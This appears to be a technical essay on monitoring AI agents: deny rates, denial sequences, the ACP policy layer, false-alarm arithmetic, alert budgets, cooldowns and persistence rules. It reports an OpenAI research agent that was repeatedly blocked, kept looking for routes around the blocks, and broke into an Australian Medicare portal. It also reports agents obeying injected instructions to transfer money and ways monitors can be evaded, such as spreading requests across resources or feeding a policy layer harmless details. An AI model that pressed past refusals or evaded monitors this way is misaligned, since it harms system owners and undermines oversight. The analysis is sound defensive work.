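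This works only if the log records the reason for each denial. *Spec: Scope Creep Detection*, a monitoring plan for agents at financial firms, relies on Microsoft's audit records, which include the resource, the policy that restricted it and the agent's version, and can include a flag for suspected prompt injection. The plan treats a week-on-week rise in blocked requests as a "soft" signal that calls for a review of prompts, data sources and controls. It treats a single attempt to use an unapproved tool as a "hard" signal that calls for immediate escalation. This ranking seems right, because one denied attempt to open the payroll system deserves attention even if the deny rate hasn't changed.

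### What the agent does after a denial

An agent's next action after a denial may be more informative than the deny rate. An incident in Australia in June 2026 offers a rough test of this idea. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a different agency, Services Australia, which runs a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patient records.

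The portal had also refused the agent before it got in. According to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, which cites Reuters, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the system repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking for another way. Chetan Arora, who teaches software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express it should have been a red flag that the agent "was denied access, then tried a different way again".

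The published accounts don't give the number of requests or refusals, so the agent's deny rate is unknown, but it may well have been low. If the agent made 300 requests to public websites and they refused nine, the rate would have been 3%, which is below the customer-records agent's rate on an ordinary day. The refusals also came from outside websites, so a log like the one in the running example would have recorded them as errors. Once the agent found a way in, its requests succeeded, which would have lowered the rate just as the incident became serious.

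The order of events is more distinctive, but only OpenAI could see all of it. The Institute could see its own refusals and Services Australia could see the portal's, but neither could see the agent move from one to the other. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

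Arora's red flag is difficult to use because operators often want a blocked agent to try another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that after a block, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. At the software company Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include at least one denial. An alert on every denial followed by a second attempt could fire in nearly all of those sessions, most of which are presumably harmless.

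The same post describes a second attempt that could have done harm. When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which would have exposed the same data to far more people. The classifier blocked it. The sequence began with a failed upload rather than a denial, so a rule about sequences should start from permission errors and other failures as well as denials.

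A narrower rule could detect attempts to reach denied data by a different route. Suppose the policy layer blocks the customer-records agent from exporting the list of customers in the north region. The agent then reads 400 of those customers' records one at a time over the next 100 minutes. Its velocity is normal, and its deny rate is only 0.25% (one denial in 401 attempts). A rule that counts allowed calls to the data covered by a recent denial would flag the agent within minutes, if the log shows each customer's region.

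The Medicare case supports watching sequences as well as rates, but it is one incident, and a rule is easy to fit to an incident after the fact. An operator should run any such rule over old logs to see how often ordinary fallbacks trigger it.

### Three denials in ten minutes

Some tools act on a fixed number of denials rather than a rate. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A limit of twenty may suit a coding session, but the customer-records agent would reach it after about 500 ordinary calls, or roughly two hours of daytime work.

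*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) sets out a stricter rule. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Fernandez tested his own software, mostly on scripted requests. The protocol (ACP) is a policy layer that takes an agent's recent history into account and gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100. A payment starts at 35 points and a read at 0, and a restricted resource adds 45. ACP approves requests that score up to 39, escalates those from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies those that score 70 or more. After three denials in ten minutes, it blocks all the agent's requests for 300 seconds (an agent cooldown).

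Allowed calls don't reset ACP's count of denials. In one test, an agent alternated between forbidden transfers and harmless reads to avoid the block. ACP stopped it after five requests, three of them denied, and refused the remaining 495. A rule that needs three denials in a row would never trigger on that pattern, which is presumably why Claude Code also has a limit for the whole session.

The rule does not account for how often an agent is normally refused. During the day, the customer-records agent makes about 40 calls in ten minutes. At a deny rate of 4%, it has a 21% chance of three or more denials in that time. If its denials fell at random, the agent would trigger its first block after about half an hour on average, even though nothing was wrong. An operator would have to raise the threshold from three denials to seven to bring the 21% chance below one in a thousand.

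In Fernandez's demonstration with a real language model, a legitimate request triggered the block. The agent could look up the weather and transfer money. The weather results contained a hidden instruction to send 9,999 to an attacker's account, and the model attempted the transfer twice. ACP denied both attempts. The agent then tried to make a legitimate transfer of $50 to a savings account. ACP denied that too and, because it was the third denial, blocked the agent for 300 seconds.

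ACP treated the three transfers alike because its score depends on the type of action and the class of resource, not on the amount or the recipient. All the accounts in the demonstration were in the restricted class, so every transfer scored 80. Fernandez notes that a real savings account would be in a lower class, so the request would score 50 and go to a person. There would then have been only two denials and no block. Stopping an agent that has twice obeyed an attacker is reasonable, but the log could mislead an analyst who looked only at the event that triggered the alert.

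### When one task's history affects another

An earlier version of ACP counted an agent's requests across all its tasks. In Fernandez's test, an agent read public data 11 times within a minute and then requested a transfer from a sensitive account. The transfer would normally have scored 50 and gone to a person, but the burst of reads added 20 points, which was enough for a denial. An operator watching the deny rate would have seen a denial triggered by the earlier reads rather than by the transfer.

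The fix was to count requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource. The transfer then scored 50 again, while 11 repeated requests within one combination still led to a denial. However, an agent can stay under the limit on each resource by spreading its requests over many of them. If every customer record is a separate resource, the customer-records agent could read 300 different customers' records in five minutes without any count rising above one. It would be better to count the customer database as a single resource.

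After the fix, all of an agent's tasks still shared one history of denials, which Fernandez defends as a valid signal. In a later test, an agent with four tools made ten ordinary requests. ACP approved seven, escalated two system audits and denied one transfer. A minute later, an injected instruction led the agent to request two more transfers, which ACP also denied. That brought the total to three denials, and ACP blocked the next six requests. An hour later, the agent repeated its original ten requests. The three past denials now added 15 points to every score, so ACP denied both audits as well as the transfer.

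The agent's deny rate had risen from 10% to 30% for the same work. Those three denials also fell within ten minutes, so under ACP's rule they should trigger another block. If the agent repeated this work every hour, it could keep triggering blocks long after the attack had ended.

With any policy layer of this kind, the operator should record the reason for each denial and exclude denials caused by an earlier block or by the agent's history from the deny rate. During the attack, ACP denied all eight requests, but six of those denials were only effects of the block.

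### How often ACP denies legitimate requests

Fernandez reports a false-denial rate of zero, but the analysis behind that figure is weak. Its first part tests 20 invented requests under five sets of thresholds, and counts a false denial when a request approved under the default settings is denied under another set. The thresholds moved by at most ten points, so the limit for a denial never fell below 60. Requests approved under the default settings score 39 or less, so this test would have found no false denials whatever requests it used.

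The second part uses the four-tool test. An hour after the attack, ACP still approved the weather lookups and user profile reads, so Fernandez counts zero false denials for safe actions. He classes the two denied audits as intentional tightening because audits already needed human review. The analysis leaves out the $50 transfer and the transfer that ACP denied because of unrelated reads, which the paper itself calls a false denial. A useful estimate would need logs from agents doing real work, with someone judging whether each denial was right.

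### Why a falling rate can also be a warning

A deny rate that drops towards zero can be good news, for example after someone grants a missing permission. But it can also mean that the policy layer no longer receives the information it needs, that someone has given the agent excessive permissions, or that the agent has found a way around the policy layer.

Fernandez measures this with the boundary activation rate, the share of decisions that are either denials or escalations. He first sent ACP 20 requests. It approved six, escalated seven and denied seven, a rate of 0.70. He then added a filter in front of ACP that replaced each request's risky details with harmless ones. ACP approved all 20, and the rate fell to 0.00. The scoring still worked correctly on the input it received. Fernandez confirmed this by sending 60 deliberately risky requests, and ACP denied them all. He gives the example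 of a company that strips details from security alerts to reduce clutter. An executive who reads the logs would find no denials and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

Fernandez also built a monitor that tracks this rate over the last 40 decisions. It raises an alert when the rate falls below 0.10 or when the rate in the newer half of the window is well below that in the older half. He tested it by filtering a growing share of requests over five batches. The comparison of halves raised an alert in the second batch, when the overall rate was still 0.57, while the fixed limit raised none until the fifth. In another test, an adversary who knew how ACP scores requests also brought the rate to zero by sending only requests that ACP approves.

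According to the paper, the fixed limit has a 95% chance of detecting a fall in the rate to 5% within one window. That figure includes windows with exactly four denials or escalations, where the rate equals the 0.10 limit rather than falling below it. Without those windows, the chance is 86%.

These settings suit an agent whose requests are often denied or escalated. The customer-records agent has a normal deny rate of 4%, so if the policy layer escalates nothing, the limit of 0.10 would raise an alert in about 93% of ordinary 40-call windows. Counting the calls since the last denial makes more sense for this agent. The chance of 170 calls in a row without a denial is 0.96¹⁷⁰, or just under one in a thousand. That many calls take about 43 minutes by day and seven hours at night. The agent gets about 127 denials a day, and each starts a new run, so chance alone would produce a run that long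 about once every eight days.

A direct test is quicker than waiting for a long run. The *Spec: Scope Creep Detection* plan requires tests in which an agent tries to open a site outside its approved list, and the system must respond and record the attempt. The operator of the customer-records agent could schedule one forbidden request every hour, label it as a test so that it doesn't count toward the deny rate, and raise an alert if the log shows anything other than a denial.

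## How many false alarms a threshold produces

The number of false alarms depends on how often ordinary activity crosses the threshold and on how many times the monitor checks:

false alarms per day = tests per day × chance that an ordinary test crosses the threshold

A monitor that tests one agent's action count every five minutes runs 288 tests a day. If the counts follow a normal curve, the chance of a z-score above 3 is 0.135%, so a threshold of 3 standard deviations (3σ) produces about 0.4 false alarms a day. An operator with one agent could tolerate that. But a company that runs 1,000 agents and tracks five measures for each runs 1,000 × 5 × 288 = 1.44 million tests a day.

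| Threshold | Chance per ordinary test | False alarms a day in 1.44 million tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3σ | 1 in 741 | 1,944 |
| 4σ | 1 in 31,574 | 46 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.4 |

If an analyst spends twenty minutes on each alert, the false alarms at 3σ take 648 hours a day, which is full-time work for 81 people. At 4σ they take about 15 hours a day, which is work for two people. The table counts only alerts for unusually high values. Adding alerts for unusually low values, to catch agents that have stopped, would double every figure.

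### Why real counts produce more alarms

High counts of tool calls are more common than the normal curve implies, and the curve's error grows as the threshold rises. The next table shows the difference for velocity alone, in a company with 1,000 copies of the customer-records agent. The last column uses a negative binomial distribution by day and a Poisson distribution at night, each with its own baseline.

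| Threshold | False alarms a day, normal curve | False alarms a day, count distributions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3σ | 389 | about 1,050 |
| 4σ | 9 | about 190 |
| 5σ | 0.08 | about 8 |

The number of false alarms is nearly three times what the normal curve predicts at 3σ, and about a hundred times what it predicts at 5σ. Raising the threshold still reduces false alarms, but by much less than the normal curve predicts. At 4σ, about 85% of the false alarms come at night, when eight calls in five minutes are enough to trigger one.

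Successive windows also tend to have similar action rates, because a busy spell usually lasts longer than five minutes. This correlation does not change the average number of false alarms if the baseline is accurate, but it makes them occur in clusters. During a two-hour product recall, each of 200 support agents could exceed its limit in all 24 windows, producing 4,800 alerts after weeks with hardly any.

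Correlation raises the average number of false alarms if the baseline covers too short a period. Suppose an operator builds the daytime baseline from one calm morning and gets a standard deviation of 4 calls instead of the true 5. A threshold of 3 standard deviations is then only 2.4 true standard deviations above the mean, and under a normal curve ordinary windows cross it about six times as often.

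### Base rates and precision

The share of alerts that are real (the precision) depends heavily on how common bad behaviour is (the base rate). Suppose one test in 10,000 covers bad behaviour, and the monitor catches 90% of those cases. Of the 1.44 million daily tests, 144 are bad, and the monitor catches about 130 of them. At 3σ it also raises 1,944 false alarms, so about 6% of the 2,074 alerts are real.

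In general, with a base rate b, a detection rate d and a chance f that an ordinary test raises an alert:

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that detects computer break-ins. Its example is a small site with a couple of dozen users, which each day writes a million log records and has two attempted intrusions. Each intrusion affects about ten records. If ten records make one event, 2 of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

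Even a detector that catches both intrusions must raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 events for about two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, the site gets 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms are real. The detection rate matters far less. When Axelsson lowered it from 100% to 70% and kept the false alarm rate at one per 100,000 events, the share of alarms that were real fell only from 66% to 58%.

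He did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers would produce more logs without a matching rise in intrusions. Agents probably make it worse, because a company that doubles its number of agents doubles its tests but may not attract twice as many attackers.

A higher threshold improves precision but misses more bad windows. If a 3σ threshold catches 90% of bad windows, and bad windows vary as much as ordinary ones, the average bad window lies about 4.3σ above the baseline mean. A 4σ threshold then catches 61% and a 5σ threshold catches 24%. The table shows the result for the 1,000 agents. Its last two columns assume that all five measures exceed the normal-curve figures by the same factor as velocity.

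| Threshold | Real alerts a day | False alarms, normal curve | Precision | False alarms, heavier tails | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3σ | 130 | 1,944 | 6% | about 5,200 | 2% |
| 4σ | 88 | 46 | 66% | about 930 | 9% |
| 5σ | 34 | 0.4 | 99% | about 41 | 45% |

A threshold that misses three-quarters of bad windows can still catch most hour-long attacks, because each attack covers twelve windows. If each window has a 24% chance of triggering an alert, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert is about 96%. Axelsson acknowledged that his assumption of one affected event per attack fits anomaly detection less well. A high threshold therefore works well against large attacks that last a while, but poorly against an attacker who adds only ten calls per window.

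### Thresholds from the normal curve or from past data

The quickest way to choose a threshold is to divide the acceptable number of false alarms by the number of tests and look up the z-score for that probability on the normal curve. For one false alarm a day in 1.44 million daily tests, this gives a threshold of about 4.8. Real counts have heavier tails than the normal curve, so that threshold is too low.

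*Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) reports an extreme case, in which a detector fitted a multivariate normal distribution to network traffic from a small office building. At a cutoff of 1%, 200 time intervals should have produced two alerts, but they produced more than 60. Some may have been justified, because the traffic included file sharing and network scans that the detector was meant to find. The fitting method also excluded the most unusual 15% of past data, which made ordinary variation look rarer than it was.

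An empirical quantile requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. The operator sorts the scores from past activity and picks the value that only a chosen share of them exceeded. But estimating a quantile that few scores exceed requires a long record. According to the documentation for *agentnorm*, an open-source library that compares each run of an agent with its earlier runs, a 0.002 quantile needs at least 500 runs. On average, only one in 500 clean runs lies beyond that quantile.

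Even 500 runs give only a rough threshold. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest of 500 past scores, there is a 5% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 0.6% or more, three times the target. A target of one false alarm in 1.44 million tests would need at least 1.44 million clean windows, which a single agent would take almost 14 years to produce. Pooling windows from many agents shortens the wait, provided the agents do similar work.

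Attacks in the historical record raise the quantile, just as old spikes raise a z-score limit. An update to the agent can also make the whole record obsolete.

With several detectors, the operator also has to divide the false-alarm rate among them. Five independent detectors that each fire on 1% of clean runs together flag about 4.9% of those runs. The *agentnorm* library therefore takes one limit on the overall false-alarm rate and divides it equally among the five detectors. If the limit is 1%, each detector gets 0.2%, which is why the library uses the 0.002 quantile.

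### Thresholds from an alert budget

An operator can also start from the number of alerts that the staff can handle. Bridges and colleagues work with p-values. A p-value is the chance that ordinary activity would produce a value at least as unusual as the one observed. If the monitor sends an alert whenever the p-value is at or below a cutoff, the expected number of alerts on ordinary activity is at most the cutoff times the number of tests. So the cutoff should be

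p-value cutoff = alert budget / number of tests

The result holds for any distribution, as long as the model behind the p-values is correct. It also holds for a mix of detectors that measure different things, so an operator doesn't have to tune each one by hand.

Suppose one analyst can investigate 24 alerts a day for the 1,000 agents. The cutoff is then 24 / 1,440,000, or about 1 in 60,000, which is a z-score of 4.15 on the normal curve. With the count distributions for the customer-records agent, the velocity limits are 46 calls by day and 11 at night. Across 1,000 such agents, these limits give about 2.6 false alarms a day, which is less than velocity's 4.8 share of the budget. The limits can't match that share more closely because counts are whole numbers, and lowering the night limit from 11 to 10 would give about 6.7 false alarms at night alone.

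Bridges and colleagues tested the method on simulated network traffic with 2,492 detectors, two for each internal address. The detectors produced about 1.57 million scores in 337 minutes. A p-value cutoff of 0.003, equivalent to the usual 3σ rule, gave about 14 alerts a minute. For a limit of one alert a minute, the formula gave a cutoff of 0.000215, which produced 0.64 alerts a minute.

With fewer alerts, precision rose from 73% to 86%, but the share of attack events that raised an alert fell from 7.6% to 0.4%. Precision would be lower at most companies, because attack events would be a smaller share of the total. The reported rates imply that about one event in twenty belonged to the attack, compared with one in 10,000 in the example above.

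In another version of the method, the monitor recalculates the cutoff every minute from the volume of data, so that busy periods do not produce more alerts than staff can handle. An attacker who knows this can flood the system with activity, which lowers the cutoff and hides the attack. Bridges and colleagues recommend monitoring the data volume with a separate detector.

An alert budget limits the average number of alerts per day, so a real surge of unusual activity still produces a surge of alerts. Comparing the actual number with the budget is also an easy way to test the model. If the expected number is 24 a day and the actual number rises to 400 and stays there, the model probably no longer describes what the agents do.

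### Thresholds from costs or a false discovery rate

A budget limits the work but ignores what a missed event would cost. Decision theory weighs the two. The monitor should send an alert when

chance of bad behaviour × cost of a miss > chance of ordinary behaviour × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a false alarm costs $20 of an analyst's time and a missed bad window costs $20,000. An alert is then worthwhile if the chance of bad behaviour is above about one in a thousand. With the same base rate and bad windows as before, the chance reaches that level at a z-score of about 2.7. At that threshold, the 1,000 agents would produce about 5,300 false alarms a day, enough to occupy 221 analysts.

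The rule fails here because it assumes an analyst always has another twenty minutes available at the same price. It also requires a base rate and the loss from each miss, both of which most operators can only guess. It is still useful for comparing agents. Missing an event causes a larger loss with an agent that issues refunds than with one that summarises meetings, so the refund agent should have a lower threshold.

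With many agents, an operator can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of alerts that are false. The standard method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The monitor sorts the p-values of all m agents in a window from smallest to largest. It then finds the last position k at which the p-value is at most k × q / m, where q is the acceptable share of false alerts, and flags the agents in positions 1 to k.

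For 1,000 agents and a q of 10%, the limits are 0.0001 for the smallest p-value, 0.0002 for the second, 0.0003 for the third, and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00002, 0.00009, 0.00025, 0.0006 and 0.0007, and the rest are well above their limits. The monitor flags three agents. The third agent's p-value is above 0.0001, but its limit is 0.0003 because two other agents have smaller p-values.

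This procedure works well when several agents misbehave at once, as they might after a bad update, but poorly when misbehaviour is rare. If nothing is wrong in a window, it still has a 10% chance of raising at least one false alarm. On a day when nothing is wrong, about 29 of the 288 windows would therefore contain false alarms. An operator can avoid this by running the procedure once on a whole day's tests, but detection will be slower. The procedure also needs p-values to be accurate even at one in ten thousand or below, so heavy tails are a problem here too.

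### Checking the same rate repeatedly

A threshold that suits a single test can produce too many false alarms when the test is repeated on the same growing record. Suppose an operator expects 1% of an agent's runs to be flagged. If the operator checks after every run whether the overall share has become significantly higher, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

The *agentnorm* documentation includes false-alarm calculations for 10,000 runs in which the true rate stays at 1%. A single binomial test at the end, with a 5% limit on false alarms, raises a false alarm in 4% of cases. Repeating the same test after every run raises at least one false alarm in 34% of cases. Repeating a test based on the normal curve, starting after 30 runs, does so in 44% of cases.

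The library offers a test that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, however often the operator checks, but it takes longer to detect a change. When the rate doubled to 2% after 1,000 clean runs, this test took a median of 1,460 runs to raise an alert, compared with 781 for the repeated binomial test. For an agent with 50 runs a day, that is about a month instead of 16 days.

### Published false-alarm rates for agent monitors

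No published study seems to report how often a z-score rule on tool-call counts raises false alarms during agents' ordinary work. The closest figure comes from the *agentnorm* library. On a live system, its detector for unusual numbers of calls per run flagged 53.6% of harmless runs by an agent it had no history for. The library now switches the detector off for new agents until it has enough data. The test covered only tens of runs on one system, and it doesn't show how often the detector raises false alarms when it has a good baseline.

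With a baseline, the results are much better, but they come from simulated data. On 2,400 clean runs, the library's five detectors together flagged 0.7%, within their 1% limit. The call-count detector caught 76% of runs with three extra copies of ordinary calls. The library's author designed both the detectors and the anomalies, and warns that a novel attack may look different.

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, tested a monitor that uses rolling z-scores and moving averages. In simulations of agents that departed from their goals, the full method had a false-alarm rate of 0.9%, compared with 2.8% for moving averages alone and 4.5% for fixed thresholds. These figures are averages over ten simulated runs, and the paper has a single, independent author. Shukla also ran the monitor on 8,400 events from a real workplace assistant but gives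 no separate false-alarm rate for them.

Even the lowest of these rates is high for a large company. If 0.9% of five-minute windows triggered a false alarm on one measure, 1,000 agents would produce about 2,600 false alarms a day. The rate also depends heavily on the setting. When set to catch 95% of anomalies of all kinds, Shukla's method had a false-alarm rate of 7.5%.

Monitors that track other simple patterns show the same trade-off. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes one that measures how often an agent cycles through the same states. On records from a coding agent, the strictest threshold raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. On two other sets of records, the monitor fired too often because the states were too coarse to separate kinds of failure. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), earlier research found that formal monitors, which check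 recorded actions against logical rules, caught most attacks but fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

A rule's precision can also be high partly because the agent often fails anyway. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested a rule that stops an agent from answering after its second tool error. When the rule fired, the agent's answer was wrong 85% of the time. But the agent was wrong on 56% of all tasks, so stopping it at random would have been right more than half the time. The rule did not help detect deliberately corrupted tool calls, because those calls ran without errors. It fired on 3.2% of tasks with a corrupted call and 3.5% of the same tasks without one.

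### Figures from companies

Snowflake, a cloud data company, is unusual in having published what its reviewers concluded. They examined 610 sessions of internal agent use that a detector had flagged:

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised work | 561 | 92.0% |

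Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were true positives, precision would be only 8%. The detector is also more sophisticated than a z-score: it analyses the sequence of requests, tool calls and results in a session to detect people using agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised purposes. Most of the flagged work was legitimate, such as security reviews and permission checks, but resembled an attack.

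A count-based monitor could do better or worse than this detector, since it looks for different things. Snowflake says the results do not represent accuracy in production. It also does not say how many sessions the detector examined, so the share of harmless sessions it flagged is unknown.

Codenotary, a company that sells agent monitoring, has published a much larger number with much less evidence. In June 2026 it announced that its product monitored over 3 million agent interactions a day and flagged about 7% of them, or roughly 210,000, as potentially unsafe or non-compliant. According to Techzine, the product looks for problems ranging from exposed passwords and prompt injections to runaway tasks and excessive token use. Codenotary did not report what share of the flags were correct. At twenty minutes per flag, an analyst would need 70,000 hours to review one day's flags, so staff at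 most companies can have read only a small fraction of them.

The 7% is therefore neither a false-alarm rate nor a rate of unsafe behaviour. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper on a defence system for agents, notes that the share of actions its system blocks does not show how many blocks were wrong. Measuring that requires examples with known answers or a sample that someone judges independently. For example, if an operator reviewed 200 randomly chosen alerts and 12 were real, the precision would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%.

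### What heavy alert loads do to reviewers

Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most about half of all alarms being false, and thought even this was generous. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories. He also cited old advice that burglars should try to defeat an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

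Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, later tested this with 51 participants, who judged simulated security alarms. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86%. The second group was slower and less precise. Its precision was lower partly because it had more false alarms to confirm by mistake. A reviewer who confirms 80% of real alarms and 20% of false ones will have a precision of 80% in the first group and 39% in the second, even if equally careful in both. The extra time is better evidence that false alarms affect how people work.

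Hospitals have far more data on alerts, although a doctor who sees a reminder is in a different position from an analyst who investigates an agent. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 clinicians who received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per patient visit, and by 10% with each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders.

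The same study found no effect from the number of patients a clinician saw, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over the following months. The number of alerts per case and the share of repeats therefore seem to matter more than caseload or time, which is a good reason for operators to suppress repeated alerts. But the data are observational, and clinicians who received more reminders may also have had more complicated patients.

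*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, the teams that handle a company's security alerts. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Despite its title, the study recorded opinions and did not measure the share of alarms that were false.

In interviews with 21 staff, Alahmadi and colleagues found that most supposed false positives were what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detects the behaviour it was built to detect, but the behaviour has a legitimate cause. The burst of lookups during the product recall is a benign trigger, while a night window with seven unrelated calls is a chance alarm. Analysts should record which kind they find, because the remedies differ. A higher threshold removes most chance alarms, but a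 benign trigger can be as large as an attack, so the analyst needs to know about events such as the recall to tell them apart.

Analysts sometimes misjudge alarms. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 staff real alarms from their own operations centre. The staff correctly judged whether an alarm indicated a security problem 83% of the time, but they could rarely justify their answers correctly.

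Errors of that size distort measured precision when real alerts are rare. At 3σ, 130 of the 2,074 daily alerts are real. If analysts misjudged 17% of both the real and the false alerts, they would confirm about 108 real alerts and 330 false ones. The operator would calculate a precision of 21%, more than three times the true figure. Having a second person recheck every confirmed alert would remove most of that error, and would take 438 reviews instead of 2,074.

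## Cooldowns, persistence rules and automatic suspension

Operators use "cooldown" to mean two things. An alert cooldown is a period after an alert during which the monitor does not send repeats of it. An agent cooldown is a period during which the agent cannot act. An operator who confuses the two in a settings file may silence the alerts about a runaway agent and leave the agent running.

An alert cooldown needs a key, which defines what counts as a repeat, and a timer for each key:

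```
when a rule detects an anomaly:
    key = (agent, rule, resource)
    if key has no timer, or its timer started 60 or more minutes ago:
        send the alert
        start the timer for key
    else:
        add 1 to the suppressed alerts for key
```

An agent cooldown acts on tool calls:

```
when an agent meets a suspension rule:
    blocked_until[agent] = now + 5 minutes

before each tool call:
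    if now < blocked_until[agent]:
        refuse the call and log the attempt
    else:
        pass the call to the policy layer
```

The alert cooldown restarts only when an alert is sent. The agent cooldown, which blocks the agent's calls, ends when the time is up or when a person lifts the block. Calls that the agent attempts during a block should not count towards another one, or an agent that keeps retrying would extend its own block indefinitely. Fernandez's block after three denials is an agent cooldown.

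### What an alert cooldown removes and hides

Suppose the customer-records agent is stuck in a loop from 10:00 to 12:00. Every five-minute window exceeds the limit, so the monitor would send 24 alerts. With a 60-minute alert cooldown it sends two, at 10:05 and 11:05.

If the cooldown is keyed only by agent, it also hides unrelated events. An injected instruction that causes a burst of denials at 10:25 would raise no alert until 11:05, and none if the burst had ended by then. Adding the rule to the key fixes this because the deny-rate alert then has its own timer. Adding the resource as well gives a loop on invoices and a theft of customer records separate timers.

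A key can also be too narrow. Snoozeweb's *Aggregate Rules*, the manual page for an alert-handling tool, gives an example with three failed logins on one server at 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20. The key is the server and the message, and the cooldown lasts 15 minutes from the first alert, so the tool suppresses the second alert but not the third. Each failure has a different process number, so the tool would suppress none of the alerts if the key included that number. If every suppressed alert restarted the timer, a fault that recurred every ten minutes would produce only one alert.

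Cohorte AI describes its cooldown as the minimum time between alerts for the same rule, but does not say whether each agent has its own cooldown. An operator with several agents should check that an alert about one doesn't silence the others. The operator should also consider how long each cooldown lasts. Cohorte's *Your AI Agent Needs a Kill Switch. Here’s How to Build One* sets 600 seconds for a critical rise in cost and 120 seconds for a medium-severity rise in response time, so in a two-hour fault the critical rule would send about 12 alerts and the less serious one about 60.

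A cooldown removes repeat alerts for the same incident but does not make the first alert more reliable. Chance false alarms rarely repeat within an hour for the same agent and measure, so a 60-minute cooldown with a separate timer for each pair would remove only about 28 of the 1,944 false alarms a day at 3σ. If the 144 bad windows in that example come from 12 hour-long attacks, the cooldown reduces the real alerts from 130 to 12, and precision appears to drop from 6% to 0.6% even though the monitor still detects every attack. Operators who use cooldowns should therefore count incidents instead of alerts.

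When many agents trigger the same rule, cooldowns still leave too many alerts. During the two-hour product recall, 200 agents could produce 4,800 alerts, and an hourly cooldown for each agent would leave 400. Grouping combines alerts from different agents into one message. Prometheus, an open-source monitoring system, waits 30 seconds by default after the first alert in a group to collect others. It then waits five minutes before reporting additions to the group, and usually three hours or more before repeating a message. If all 200 agents crossed their limits in the same window, the analyst would get one message. That message should list the largest deviations first, since one of the 200 agents might be under attack.

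### Persistence rules

A persistence rule raises an alert only if the anomaly lasts or recurs. The simplest version requires two consecutive windows above the threshold. At 3σ, the chance of a false alarm in any one window is 1 in 741, so the chance of two in a row is 1 in 549,081 if windows are independent. That reduces the 1,944 false alarms a day to about 3.

To get the same result from single windows, the operator would need a threshold of about 4.6σ. That threshold catches 36% of the bad windows from the earlier example, while the two-window rule at 3σ catches 81% of pairs of consecutive bad windows. The two-window rule delays the alert by one window. If a fault starts at 10:02, the alert goes out at 10:10 instead of 10:05.

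Successive windows are rarely independent, and correlation removes much of the gain. The table assumes that the scores follow a normal curve:

| Correlation between successive windows | False alarms a day with the two-window rule |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | about 3 |
| 0.5 | about 120 |
| 0.8 | about 530 |

A persistence rule helps even less during long busy spells. In the product recall, it would remove only the first of each agent's 24 alerts. An operator can measure the benefit by counting how often one high window follows another in the agent's log.

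The rule also misses anything that fits into one window. An attacker who copies 300 records in five minutes and then stops would never trigger it, so an extreme count, say above 8σ, should still raise an alert at once.

Persistence rules can also miss intermittent activity. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its Site Reliability Workbook, describes a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alert that requires ten minutes of continuous failure never fires, because the timer resets whenever the service recovers. Three such failures use up 35% of the service's error budget, the number of failed requests allowed in 30 days. A fixed duration also delays alerts for severe failures as long as for minor ones. If the rule requires an hour of failure, a total outage will use 140% of the monthly budget before the alert fires.

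For these reasons Google advises against duration requirements in alerts of this kind, though it accepts that they can occasionally help to filter out very short-lived noise. Robust Perception's *For Clause*, from a training course on Prometheus, recommends always requiring a duration of at least five minutes, because brief blips are common. A five-minute window already smooths out most blips in an agent's action count, so there is little reason to require more than one extra window.

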